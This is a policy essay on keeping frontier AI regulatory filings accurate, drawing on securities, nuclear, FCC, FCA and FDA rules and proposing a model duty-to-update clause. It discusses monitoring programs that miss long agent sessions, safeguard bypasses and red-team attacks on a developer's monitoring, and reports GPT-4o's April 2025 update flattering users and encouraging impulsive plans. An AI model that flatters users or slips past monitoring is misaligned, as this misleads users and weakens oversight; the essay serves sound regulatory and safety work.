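The securities rule comes first because the state AI laws resemble it most. A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency decided to cap the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, and its share price fell 41%. An investor sued, and the case reached the US Supreme Court as *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024).

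Securities regulations required Macquarie to disclose known trends likely to affect its revenue. The investor argued that breaking this requirement also broke Rule 10b-5(b), which bans false statements and leaving out facts needed to keep "statements made" from misleading. The Court unanimously disagreed. It distinguished a half-truth, which is true as far as it goes but lacks a critical qualification, from a pure omission, where the company says nothing and its silence has no special meaning. Rule 10b-5(b) covers only half-truths. The Securities and Exchange Commission can still punish a company for breaking the disclosure requirement, but private investors cannot use Rule 10b-5(b) to do so.

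Suppose a developer has a program that monitors the AI agents it uses internally, and knows that the program skips every session longer than two hours. If the developer's report says that the program checks the agents' work but leaves out this gap, the report is a half-truth. If the report never mentions monitoring, leaving out the gap is a pure omission.

The ban in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* covers "a materially false or misleading statement" and does not mention omissions. New York's wording is the same, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois ban in similar terms. All three therefore resemble Rule 10b-5(b) and probably cover the half-truth about monitoring but not the silence. Courts in these states could decide otherwise, because *Macquarie* interprets a federal rule about private lawsuits and the AI laws leave enforcement to public officials.

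Another part of the state laws does cover some omissions. New York's attorney general can seek penalties when a large developer fails to publish "a compliant document", so a transparency report that left out a required item would break the law even if every sentence in it were true. Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 similarly creates liability for leaving a required fact out of a registration statement, and the Supreme Court contrasted it with Rule 10b-5(b) for that reason. But the state laws require few items, and the developer only has to include them when it publishes the report.

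Legislators have considered broader wording that covers omissions. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, an earlier version of New York's law also prohibited knowing "omissions" in safety documents, but the amended ban does not include that word. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, would make it a violation "to omit a material fact" in a certification to the attorney general.

The good-faith exception narrows the bans further. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists it among the amendments that cut back SB 53. The exception protects only statements that are both honest and reasonable, so an honest but careless claim doesn't qualify. The bigger problem for updating is that a statement is judged only as of the time the developer made it. If a developer correctly reported in March that its monitoring program checked every session, and a software update broke the program in April,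 the March statement remains protected. Repeating it in a new document in May, after the company knows about the failure, would not be in good faith. A state might argue that leaving the old report online repeats the statement every day, but the text doesn't settle this.

The exception also does not specify whose good faith counts. A spokesperson can sincerely repeat a claim that someone on the engineering team knows to be false.

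Companies can still get into serious trouble over half-truths under other laws. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian and dragged her roughly 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging. The full account came out only after California suspended Cruise's permit. In a shareholder lawsuit, the court compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and allowed key claims to proceed. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), who describe the case in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, expect courts to use AI incident reports in the same way.

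A ban on misleading statements can also discourage companies from talking at all. A discussion on the website LessWrong, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, includes the objection that an AI company is probably safest saying nothing about catastrophic risk. This seems right for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. This incentive to stay silent is the best argument for pairing the ban with a duty to update, because a developer that must report a fact gains nothing from keeping quiet about it.

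### Which statements must stay true

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses broadcasters and other users of the US airwaves. Its rule *Substantial and significant changes in information furnished by applicants to the Commission* (47 CFR 1.65) makes an applicant responsible for the "continuing accuracy and completeness" of what it has filed. The applicant must amend the application when the information is "no longer substantially accurate and complete in all significant respects". It must also report a substantial change in any other matter that may affect the decision, even if the application never mentioned it. This last requirement covers pure omissions, which Rule 10b-5(b) does not.

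Copying this rule word for word would be a serious mistake, because it applies only to a pending application. The duty ends once the FCC's decision is no longer open to reconsideration or appeal. After that, the rule requires broadcasters to report, once a year, only certain rulings against them that bear on their character. The duty in regulation 20 of the UK's payment services rules, *Duty to notify changes*, also ends when the regulator decides the application. A frontier model will probably change more in the six months after approval than in the weeks before it, so a duty to update for AI has to last as long as the licence.

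The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), or 10 CFR 50.9, requires the information that applicants and licensees provide to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The same standard applies to records they must keep but do not have to submit. This is useful for AI because most of the evidence behind a filing, such as test logs and records of safeguard failures, stays inside the company.

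Risk assessments need slightly different treatment, because a forecast can turn out wrong even when every fact was reported correctly. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, requires them in *SUP 15.6 Inaccurate, false or misleading information* to take reasonable steps to ensure that facts are accurate and that estimates and judgements are "fairly and properly based after appropriate enquiries". Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would have to report the correct number of tests it ran. It would also need good grounds for concluding that a model cannot help a novice build a weapon, and would have to tell the regulator if those grounds no longer held.

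The FCA also combines the duty to update with the duty to correct. A firm must notify the FCA when it learns that information it supplied was or may have been false or incomplete, or "has or may have changed in a material particular". The notice must include the correct information and explain why the firm supplied the wrong information. The payments regulation puts material changes in one paragraph and newly apparent inaccuracies in the next. Separating them is slightly better for AI, because a developer filling in a form has to say whether the information changed or was never right. Developers will be tempted to report an original error as a later change.

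### Open standards and closed lists

After choosing the statements, the drafter must describe the other facts that a developer has to report. The drafter can use an open standard, such as Principle 11 of the FCA's rulebook, which requires a firm to disclose "anything relating to the firm of which the FCA would reasonably expect notice". Alternatively, a closed list names each reportable event.

Two changes described earlier show how a list differs from an open standard. A list that included "new tools" would catch a browsing tool immediately, and a junior employee could apply it. It would miss the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon's researchers found, unless it also included bypasses discovered by outsiders. Principle 11 would in theory cover both changes. But Anthropic thought the bypass was minor, so under an open standard it could have decided in good faith that the government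 would not expect notice. An open standard works well only if the company can predict what the regulator cares about, and a new regulator has no history on which to base that prediction.

The FCA uses both methods. Its *SUP 15.3 General notification requirements* lists matters that Principle 11 covers, such as a new type of product, a significant change to an outsourcing arrangement or a significant failure of controls, and introduces the list with "includes, but is not limited to". Guidance in force since 1 June 2026 gives numbers for some of these matters. For example, a firm should notify the FCA of circumstances that it considers may harm at least 40% of a product's customers or cost two or more consumers over £10,000 each. It should also report a likely redress bill of £10 million, or of half the product's annual revenue.

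A list of reportable changes combined with an open standard suits frontier AI best, because the list covers foreseeable changes and the standard covers the rest. The numerical thresholds could come from the scale for judging bypasses that Anthropic and other companies have proposed. If the regulator set the score at which a bypass must be reported, the two sides could still argue about the score, but they would be using the same scale.

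A duty to update also works better with defined terms. In the Cruise case, the court rejected the claims about the phrase "fully driverless" because reasonable investors would have understood it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. "Level 4" autonomy, however, had a technical definition that the court could compare with the company's statements. Pao and colleagues therefore advise companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public. A regulator should want defined technical terms in a filing, because nobody can tell when a vague claim like "robust monitoring" has stopped being true.

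### Whose knowledge starts the clock

Suppose the licence filing of the developer whose monitoring program skips long sessions says the program checks all of them. A software update breaks the program, and ten days later, on day 1, an engineer finds the gap and logs it. On day 20 the company's lawyer reads the log and concludes that the filing is wrong. The older rules set very different deadlines for reporting this gap.

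| Rule | What starts the clock | Last day to report |
|---|---|---|
| FCC | The filed information stops being accurate, ten days before the engineer notices | Day 21, if the application is still pending |
| NRC | The licensee identifies the information as having a significant safety implication | Day 22, weekends aside, if the lawyer is the first to do so; no deadline if nobody does |
| FCA | The firm has information that reasonably suggests an inaccuracy | Day 1, since the firm must notify "immediately" |
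| Securities Rule 10b-5(b) | Nothing, until the company makes a misleading statement | No deadline |

The FCC's 30-day period starts when the facts change, so most of it can pass before a company knows there is a problem. The rule makes an exception for "good cause", which would presumably help a developer that could not have known.

The nuclear rule has the shortest fixed period but the weakest condition for starting it. A licensee violates the two-day duty "only if" it fails to report information that it "has identified" as having a significant implication for public health and safety or common defence and security. This protects an operator from being punished for misjudging an ambiguous reading, but it also means that a company that never evaluates the engineer's log cannot violate this duty. The NRC can accept this gap because the paragraph is a backstop. It covers only information that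 other reporting rules don't already require, and nuclear operators are subject to many such rules. An AI law that copied only this paragraph would lack those other rules.

The state AI laws use different starting points for incident reporting deadlines. In this example, the engineer discovered the gap on day 1 and the lawyer discovered what it meant on day 20. If a 72-hour limit begins at the company's own "determination", the report is due on day 23. If it begins when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief, the report is due on day 4. California's starting point, "discovery", could mean day 1 or day 20. That 19-day difference is longer than the whole period during which Anthropic needed an export licence for Fable 5.

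Reasonable belief is therefore the better starting point, but it is not enough alone. New York's clock starts when "the frontier developer" learns the facts, and a company learns only through its staff. Its lawyers could argue that the company does not know what is in an engineer's log until a manager reads it. The clause should rule out this argument by naming the roles whose knowledge counts as the company's: building, testing, securing and monitoring the system. It should not include every employee, because a salesperson who hears a rumour about a bypass cannot judge it.

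A company may hold relevant information that none of its staff know. AI agents now do much of the testing and coding at leading companies, and an agent could record the monitoring gap in a log that no human opens for a month. The FCA's phrase "has information" is wide enough to include an unread log, while "becomes aware" probably isn't. It would be unreasonable to treat a company as knowing every line of every log, but reasonable to treat it as knowing about an automated alert, because it set up the alert to draw attention to a problem.

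A developer might keep its engineers and lawyers apart so that it can claim not to know what it should have reported. The FCC's rule addresses this in its provision on broadcasters' character, which requires them to make "diligent, good faith efforts to become knowledgeable" of the rulings they must report. Connecticut's recently enacted S.B. 5 takes another approach. According to Pao and colleagues, it requires large frontier developers to send their officers and directors a quarterly summary of anonymised internal reports of catastrophic risk. Quarterly summaries are too infrequent to serve as updates, but leaders who receive them can hardly claim ignorance of the risks they describe.

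### How long the clock runs

A developer knows in advance about any change it decides to make, so it doesn't need a period of days in which to report it. The FCA already requires advance notice from larger managers of alternative investment funds, which include hedge funds. These managers must notify it "before implementing any material changes" to the conditions of their permission, in particular to the information in their application. The EU code takes the same approach to AI models.

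The duty to update needs a deadline for reporting facts that the developer discovers. "Immediately" sets no date against which to check compliance, and a company that takes a week can always say it was still working out what had happened. The FCC's wording, "as promptly as possible and in any event within 30 days", is more practical because it requires promptness and also sets an outer limit. But 30 days is too long for AI, since the entire Fable 5 episode would have fitted within it. The nuclear rule's deadline of two working days is realistic for serious matters if the first notice can be short.

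The usual objection to starting the clock early and keeping the period short is over-reporting. Engineers log suspicions all the time, and most come to nothing, so notices about them could overwhelm a small state office. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, concede that material changes may be frequent and that reporting each one could encourage developers to rush their reports or file them improperly.

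The threshold is part of the answer. "Reasonably suggests" excludes a hunch, and the fact must bear on a filed statement or on something the regulator would expect to know. The other part is to make the first notice easy to file. If the correct information is not yet available, a British firm may send it "as soon as possible afterwards". An AI developer could similarly file three sentences on day 3 and withdraw them on day 10 if the engineer was mistaken. Charnock and colleagues also favour a proposal to scale the depth of each report to the increase in risk, so that a routine report on an unchanged system mostly reaffirms the last one. The regulator would still carry a burden, and an office with a handful of staff should start with a narrower list and widen it later.

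### Who receives the update and who signs it

An update should go to one named office, so that the developer has one deadline and one receipt. Nuclear licensees notify the administrator of their NRC region. British firms normally write to their usual supervisory contact, and the FCA warns that a voicemail is unlikely to count as proper notice. The secret federal framework, by contrast, has no single office in charge. If other agencies need the information, the receiving office can share it with them, as New York's law allows with incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk.

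Requiring a signature makes a particular person check the facts. New York requires a large developer to name three contacts to receive inquiries, but it doesn't require anyone to sign the safety filings. The FCA may assume that whoever sends a notification has the firm's authority, so it suggests that firms consider procedures to control who sends one. An AI law could go further and require a senior officer to sign. Pao and colleagues recommend that companies document the factual basis for each AI-related claim before making it, and the officer could rely on that record.

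If the first notice needs a senior officer's approval, however, the engineer's discovery will go unreported until meetings are held, which could recreate the 19-day gap. It is better to let a designated technical employee send the first notice and to require the officer's signature only on the full one.

### What to keep current about internal use

Disclosures are hardest to keep up to date for models that a company uses internally, because these models can change continuously and often have no release date to prompt a new filing. The state laws require summaries of risk assessments for internal use but do not specify which facts about that use a developer must report.

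Charnock and colleagues propose fifteen questions to fill this gap. They cover models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. A model counts even if the public can also use it, so a developer could not escape the questions by releasing a version. The authors suggest starting with four disclosures that they think offer large benefits at little cost or risk to companies:

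- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models;
- which safeguards apply to the internal models;
- what share of changes to the training process for frontier models a human expert reviews, and how.

The last of these suits a duty to update particularly well, because a developer can express it as a floor. If the filing says that experts review at least 80% of the changes, the developer has to report when the share drops to 60%, but not when it moves from 91% to 88%. A regulator might reasonably add another of the fifteen, on how long the models usually work without human direction, because a shift from minutes to days would greatly increase the damage an unnoticed fault could do.

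Other facts belong in a regular report. The share of computing power that goes to internal models fluctuates, so Charnock and colleagues would average it over a month. They recommend a report whenever internal use changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They prefer a separate document to a chapter in the system card, because ongoing research that does not lead to a particular release might otherwise go unreported.

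"Significant change" still needs a definition. Delaney and colleagues suggest defining it as a change that invalidates the developer's published safety case, which is its argument that the use is safe enough. This is close to the EU code's test for updating a Model Report. Charnock and colleagues would also require developers to report every new privileged use, even if they think the old safety case covers it. This addition is sensible because otherwise the developer alone would decide whether its safety case still held.

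In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working on the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

### What a developer may withhold

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this from competitors. A sudden shift of computing power to internal work could reveal that a new model is coming, and Charnock and colleagues worry that rivals might speed up their own research in response. They propose publishing only broad or normalised figures, delaying some details and giving the rest to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. The state laws already allow companies to redact trade secrets from published documents. The drafter has to keep this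 permission from covering the regulator's copy, because an official who receives a redacted update cannot tell whether the missing information was important.

A company may be reluctant to disclose information that would show officials its safeguards are weak, even if competitors would never see it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that confidentiality cannot keep officials from learning of such weaknesses, and drafters should not try to.

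Security is a harder objection. A file describing every known way past every leading model's safeguards would be extremely valuable to an attacker, and more so as developers report more. Charnock and colleagues reply that auditors in other industries routinely exchange sensitive material through encrypted channels. They also point out that outside scrutiny finds flaws. David Rein of METR, for example, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Both points are fair, but encrypting a file in transit does not protect it once it is on a government server.

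A better solution is for developers to send the regulator less detail. To judge whether a filing is still true, the regulator has to know that a bypass exists, what it unlocks, how easily someone could use it and whether the developer has fixed it. The regulator rarely needs the exact steps, which the developer can keep and demonstrate when officials want proof. New York also exempts incident reports and reports on internal-use risk from its public records law, and updates would need the same protection.

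### A model clause

The clause below assumes that a licensing regulator ("the Office") has recorded an approved baseline and attached a schedule of reportable matters to the licence.

> 1. While the licence lasts, the licensee must keep the statements in the approved baseline accurate and complete in all material respects.
> 2. The licensee must notify the Office when it has information that reasonably suggests that a baseline statement (a) is no longer true or (b) was wrong or incomplete when made. It must also notify the Office of anything else about the system that the Office would reasonably expect to know, including the matters in the Schedule.
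> 3. The licensee has information when a person who builds, tests, secures or monitors the system for it has that information, or when an automated alert records it. The licensee must search diligently for such information.
> 4. The licensee must notify the Office before making a change that would make a baseline statement untrue. In every other case it must notify the Office as soon as possible, and at the latest within two working days if the information suggests a serious risk to public safety or to the security of model weights, or ten working days otherwise.
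> 5. A first notice may be incomplete and is not an admission of a breach. A senior officer must sign a full notice within ten working days after the first, giving the correct facts and explaining the change or error.
> 6. The licensee may redact what it publishes but not what it sends to the Office, except to replace instructions for defeating a safeguard with a description of their effect. It must demonstrate the method if the Office asks.

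"While the licence lasts" keeps the duty in force after the licence is granted, whereas the FCC rule covers only pending applications. "Approved baseline" ties the duty to a written list, so the developer does not have to guess which sentences in hundreds of pages the regulator relied on. "In all material respects", from the nuclear rule, means the developer does not have to report minor errors such as typos.

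In paragraph 2, the time limit runs from the engineer's day 1 because of the words "reasonably suggests". Because (a) and (b) are separate, the developer must say whether the regulator based its original decision on false information. The last sentence covers pure omissions, and the word "including" means the Schedule is not a closed list.

Paragraph 3 is meant to stop a company from arguing that it knew nothing until its lawyer did. The words "for it" cover contractors, who often run safety tests. The duty to make diligent efforts is aimed at companies that would prefer not to look for information they might have to disclose.

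The first sentence of paragraph 4 sets only the time for telling the Office about a planned change, not whether the Office must approve it. The two-day limit comes from the nuclear rule. The ten-working-day limit is a judgement, though China already gives providers the same period to update their filings. For the broken monitoring program, the first notice would be due around day 3 if the unwatched agents could reach model weights, and otherwise around day 15. Either way, the Office would receive the notice before the lawyer opened the log.

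The words "may be incomplete" and "not an admission" make it easier to file early, and the EU code already says that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The officer signs only the full notice, so the first notice does not have to wait for a signature. Paragraph 6 lets the company keep its secrets from the public but show the Office everything except the instructions for carrying out an attack, and the Office can still ask to watch a demonstration.

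## Which changes need approval, which need notice and which need only a record

The model clause requires a developer to tell the Office about a planned change in advance, but it does not specify whether the developer must wait for an answer. Older regimes settle this by sorting changes into three classes: those that need the regulator's approval first, those that need only a notice, and those that the company need only record in writing, for inspectors to see on request. The regulator becomes a bottleneck if too many changes need approval, but when too many are only recorded, the running system drifts from the approved baseline without anyone outside the company knowing.

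### The nuclear test

A nuclear power station has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the accidents it must withstand. This is the closest equivalent to an approved baseline. The operator may depart from it without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but only after working through 10 CFR 50.59, the rule set out in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*:

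1. The operator decides whether the proposal is a "change" at all. It is one if it affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. Tests that use equipment outside the bounds of the report also count.
2. It checks whether the change would alter the technical specifications, which are part of the licence itself. If so, it needs a licence amendment.
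3. It asks eight questions about the change. A single yes means that it must obtain an amendment before going ahead.
4. If every answer is no, it can make the change. It must write down its reasons and send the NRC a summary of all such changes at least every 24 months.

The eight questions adapt to AI fairly well, though some fit better than others.

| Would the change... | Possible counterpart for a frontier model |
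|---|---|
| cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already evaluated? | Users get help with a weapon more often than the filing estimated |
| cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions? | A filter misses more dangerous requests |
| cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident already evaluated? | A more capable model gives an attacker better help |
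| cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of a malfunction? | The agents that a monitoring program watches gain access to model weights, so a gap in monitoring matters more |
| make a different type of accident possible? | A model that could only write text can now run code |
| make a malfunction with a different result possible? | A monitor that used to fail with an alarm can now fail silently |
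| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds back radioactive material? | The filter falls below the minimum block rate in the filing, or the developer lowers that minimum |
| depart from the method of evaluation in the safety report? | The developer replaces the test on which the regulator relied |

The last question deserves more attention than it usually gets in discussions of AI, because a developer whose model fails a safety test can either retrain the model or find reasons to prefer another test. The nuclear rule treats a switch of calculation method as a change in its own right, so an operator can't resolve a problem just by choosing a more lenient formula. It may alter parts of its method only if the results stay essentially the same or become more conservative, and it may adopt a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the purpose.

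Operators used to have to determine whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question", and they applied the criteria inconsistently. The Commission told its staff to draft a rule that would allow "minimal" increases (NRC 1999). That gave operators some leeway, but the regulation does not define "minimal" numerically.

In July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed letting an operator answer the two questions about frequency and likelihood with calculated risk, mainly the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core and of a large early release of radioactive material. The operator's risk model would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC must already have accepted that model in an earlier application. The plant would also have to keep its safety margins and its layers of independent protection.

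No AI developer could meet those conditions today. Nobody has an accepted estimate of how often a given model will contribute to a catastrophe, so neither a developer nor a regulator could prove whether a change causes "more than a minimal increase" in that frequency. The questions about new types of accident, numerical limits and methods of evaluation don't need such an estimate. An AI regulator should rely mainly on those questions, and use measured quantities such as a filter's block rate for the others.

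The same proposal would relax the question about methods by letting operators switch to a new method without approval if they followed an NRC-approved programme for checking their computer models. The NRC argues that the present rule discourages operators from adopting better tools, because each one may need an amendment. AI developers have the same problem to a greater degree, since a test that every new model passes soon stops being informative. Approving a developer's process for validating its tests, instead of each test, would be a reasonable way to let the tests improve. It would also need officials who can judge whether a validation process is sound, however well its description is written.

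### How the FDA sorts device changes

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses more classes. Its strictest route to market, premarket approval, applies to the riskiest medical devices. FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* describes what their makers must do afterwards:

- **Approval first.** A new medical use or a significant change in design goes through a full review, with substantial clinical data. Other significant changes, including changes to software, need a supplement with a nominal 180-day review. The FDA can settle minor ones in a joint meeting with the maker.
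- **Notice.** A maker that changes its manufacturing methods sends a notice and can go ahead after 30 days unless the FDA finds the notice inadequate. An inadequate notice that contains the right data becomes a supplement with a 135-day review.
- **Record.** Changes that don't affect safety or effectiveness go into an annual report or the company's own files. A new colour for a label doesn't even need a line in the annual report.

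The FDA first considers what data, if any, the maker needs to show that a changed device is safe and effective. The same approach would help with AI. If the developer can still use the tests in the original filing to show that the changed model is safe, a notice with new results should be enough. If the developer needs a new test because the model can now do something the old ones never measured, the regulator should review the model before its public release.

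Many lower-risk devices reach the market through a simpler process called a 510(k), in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker must file again before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". According to FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), the agency and manufacturers sometimes interpreted words such as "significant" and "major" differently, and the agency has published guidance on them since 1997. Companies must assess a change even if they call it a "hot fix", a "patch" or a "tweak", because these are all design changes. They must also consider side effects, such as an operating system upgrade that disrupts the software controlling a device.

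### Approving future changes in advance

Makers of AI-enabled devices want to retrain their software regularly, and a new submission each time would be slow. Congress therefore created the predetermined change control plan in December 2022. The maker submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews them together. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a change that is consistent with an approved plan needs no supplement.

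FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divided a plan into three parts, which the 2025 edition keeps. The description of modifications lists each planned change. The modification protocol covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it against pass marks fixed in advance, and release the update. In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks.

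Suppose a company sells software that detects tumours in scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on new scans of the same kind, or to accept images from another make of scanner. The company could not use the plan to add heart disease diagnosis, because changes must stay within the device's intended use. The 2024 guidance recommended that plans contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify. It also allowed for software that updates itself automatically, and suggested that makers limit the range of such updates.

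A plan also binds the company that wrote it. If the company releases a retrained version that missed its pass mark, it has deviated from the plan, and the FDA can seize the device or seek an injunction. Changing the plan will generally require a new submission, because otherwise a company could lower the pass mark after a disappointing test.

Plans of this kind would suit several routine changes to frontier AI, such as Anthropic's response to the Fable 5 bypass. A plan could have allowed the company to retrain its classifier whenever somebody reported a new technique, as long as the new version blocked at least 99% of attempts, did no worse on older attacks and kept false alarms under a set limit. The regulator would have reviewed the method once and then received the results.

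These plans suit a new generation of models much less well. A tumour detector has one job, and its maker can state in advance what would count as better performance. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that its dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Nobody can set a pass mark for an unforeseen capability. A plan for further training should therefore include a ceiling on computing power and a rule that any unexplained jump in a dangerous capability removes the update from the plan.

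### Who decides what counts as substantial

Under the nuclear and device rules, the regulator writes the test and the company applies it. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the developer does both, since a large developer sets the test for a "substantially modified" model in its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also produce transparency reports, but they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may have no test to judge them by.

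There is a decent case for this arrangement. The developer's engineers know which changes affect behaviour, and legislators writing a definition in 2023 would probably have focused on training and missed longer reasoning at the time of use. The developer's choice also has legal force, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). But the fine applies only to departures from the framework, so a company can write a narrow test that never counts new tools, follow it perfectly and publish almost nothing.

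The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, would define a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its three examples are a new option for customers to fine-tune the model, the release of model weights, and a new feature. The new Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue criteria through the normal public comment procedure. The developer would still describe in its framework how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified.

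Common criteria would let officials compare companies and would remove the incentive to write a narrow test. But it is unclear whether thoroughly retraining a model counts under the definition if the developer doesn't change how it deploys the model. Elsewhere the bill mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside "other substantial modification", which suggests that it does. Wider internal use falls outside the definition because it isn't deployment. The definition is also slightly circular, since the developer's own framework largely determines when an assessment is necessary. The criteria could fix much of this, but the bill requires a yearly review only of its rules on frameworks, not of these criteria.

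The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models set a numerical threshold for companies that modify somebody else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^25. A small firm that adapts a large model for legal work can see at once that it is far below this, and that certainty is valuable to thousands of businesses that have no compliance department.

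Computing power is a poor measure of danger, however. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals can use a tiny fraction of the computing power of the original training, and switching off a filter requires no training. The one-third rule determines who is responsible for a modified model, and regulators shouldn't use it to decide when the original developer must report its own changes. The Commission doesn't use it that way. Its guidelines treat the original developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's life, and the code's rules on updating Model Reports apply throughout. Kodama and Chen note that companies that haven't signed the code may also have to give the AI Office more detail about their modifications.

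For licensed developers, the division of labour used in nuclear regulation is the best of these approaches. The regulator should write the questions and a short list of changes that always need approval. For every other change, the developer should answer the questions in writing and sign the answers. This uses the developer's own knowledge and gives inspectors a document they can check against the facts.

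### Eight typical changes

The sorting below uses the nuclear questions, the FDA's test of what new evidence a change requires, and how easily the developer could undo the change. Most AI updates run on the developer's own servers, so the developer can reverse them in hours. That justifies a less strict class than a reactor change with the same uncertainty would get.

| Change | Usual class | Reason | What would alter the class |
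|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Notice before release, under an approved plan | Training can add capabilities that nobody intended, but the existing tests can detect many of them | Approval if there is no plan, or if a result falls outside its limits |
| New standing instructions | Record | Developers rewrite them often and can restore the old text quickly | Notice if they affect what the model refuses or how it handles dangerous subjects |
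| Loosened filter | Approval | The regulator accepted the model's risks partly because of the filter | Notice if an approved plan allows the adjustment and the block rate stays above its minimum |
| New tools | Approval for a new kind of access, such as running code or making payments | The model can now cause harm in ways that the filing never analysed | Record for another tool of a kind already approved, such as a second search engine |
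| Larger reasoning budget | Notice before release, with tests at the new setting | The model may do much better on dangerous tasks even though its weights are the same | Approval if it crosses a capability threshold in the filing |
| Wider internal use in AI research | Notice before the change | No customer sees it, so the regulator has no other way to learn of it | Approval if human review falls below the floor in the filing, or if the model gains control over its own safeguards |
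| New class of customers | Notice | The system is the same, but different people may use it for different purposes | Approval if the new customers get weaker safeguards |
| Release of weights | Approval | The developer can't recall copies, and users can remove the safeguards | Nothing |

Some of these placements are open to dispute, and internal use is probably the hardest to place. A model that writes the training code for its successor could do more lasting damage than one that answers customers' questions, which favors requiring approval. But research teams change their methods every week, and an office that had to approve each change would either halt the work or approve everything without scrutiny. Licensees could instead give prior notice of changes and need approval only when human review would fall below a set minimum, like the one in the list of facts to keep current.

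Under the entry on customers, a licence for Fable 5 would not have covered Mythos 5, even though the partners who received Mythos 5 used it for defence.

Changes to standing instructions need only be recorded in a log, because most are trivial. The log must be complete enough to reconstruct the sequence later, since a regulator may need to assess the combined effect of many small changes. Each entry should give the date, the old and new versions, the answers to the regulator's questions and the name of the person who answered them.

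### When the classification goes out of date

A change that was sorted correctly at first needs to be sorted again if it grows. Boeing added a system called MCAS to its 737 MAX airliner to correct how the plane handled in certain manoeuvres. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. In the original design, it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and only at high speed. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Indonesia's accident investigators gave both figures in their 2019 report on the crash of Lion Air flight 610.

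The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a 2019 panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not consistently updated the safety assessments as the design of MCAS changed. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had sent the FAA no certification documents detailing the revision to MCAS. FAA flight test staff knew about the revision, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need told the inspector general that they had not known. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

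Boeing was still seeking approval for the aircraft in 2016, so this was not a change to a licensed product, but the nuclear questions fit it closely. A system that can push the nose down four times as far has more serious consequences when it malfunctions, so anyone who had repeated the question about consequences after the flight tests would have struggled to answer no. The flight test staff knew about the change, but this did little good because the information never reached the people deciding on pilot training. An AI regulator should therefore require the developer to repeat the classification whenever a planned change is altered before release, and to send the new result to everyone who relied on the earlier one.

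OpenAI's failure in April 2025 was much less serious and had a different cause. On 25 April the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signals that had limited flattery.

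OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it didn't proactively announce the change.

A change control plan written in early 2025 would probably have used those same evaluations, and the update would have passed. The state laws would not have helped either, since flattery is far from a catastrophic risk as they define it. The testers' unease was the best evidence available, but it had no formal weight. A plan for a frontier model should let a tester's written objection stop an automatic release until a named person has answered it. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even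 when the metrics look good.

### Does prior approval delay safety fixes?

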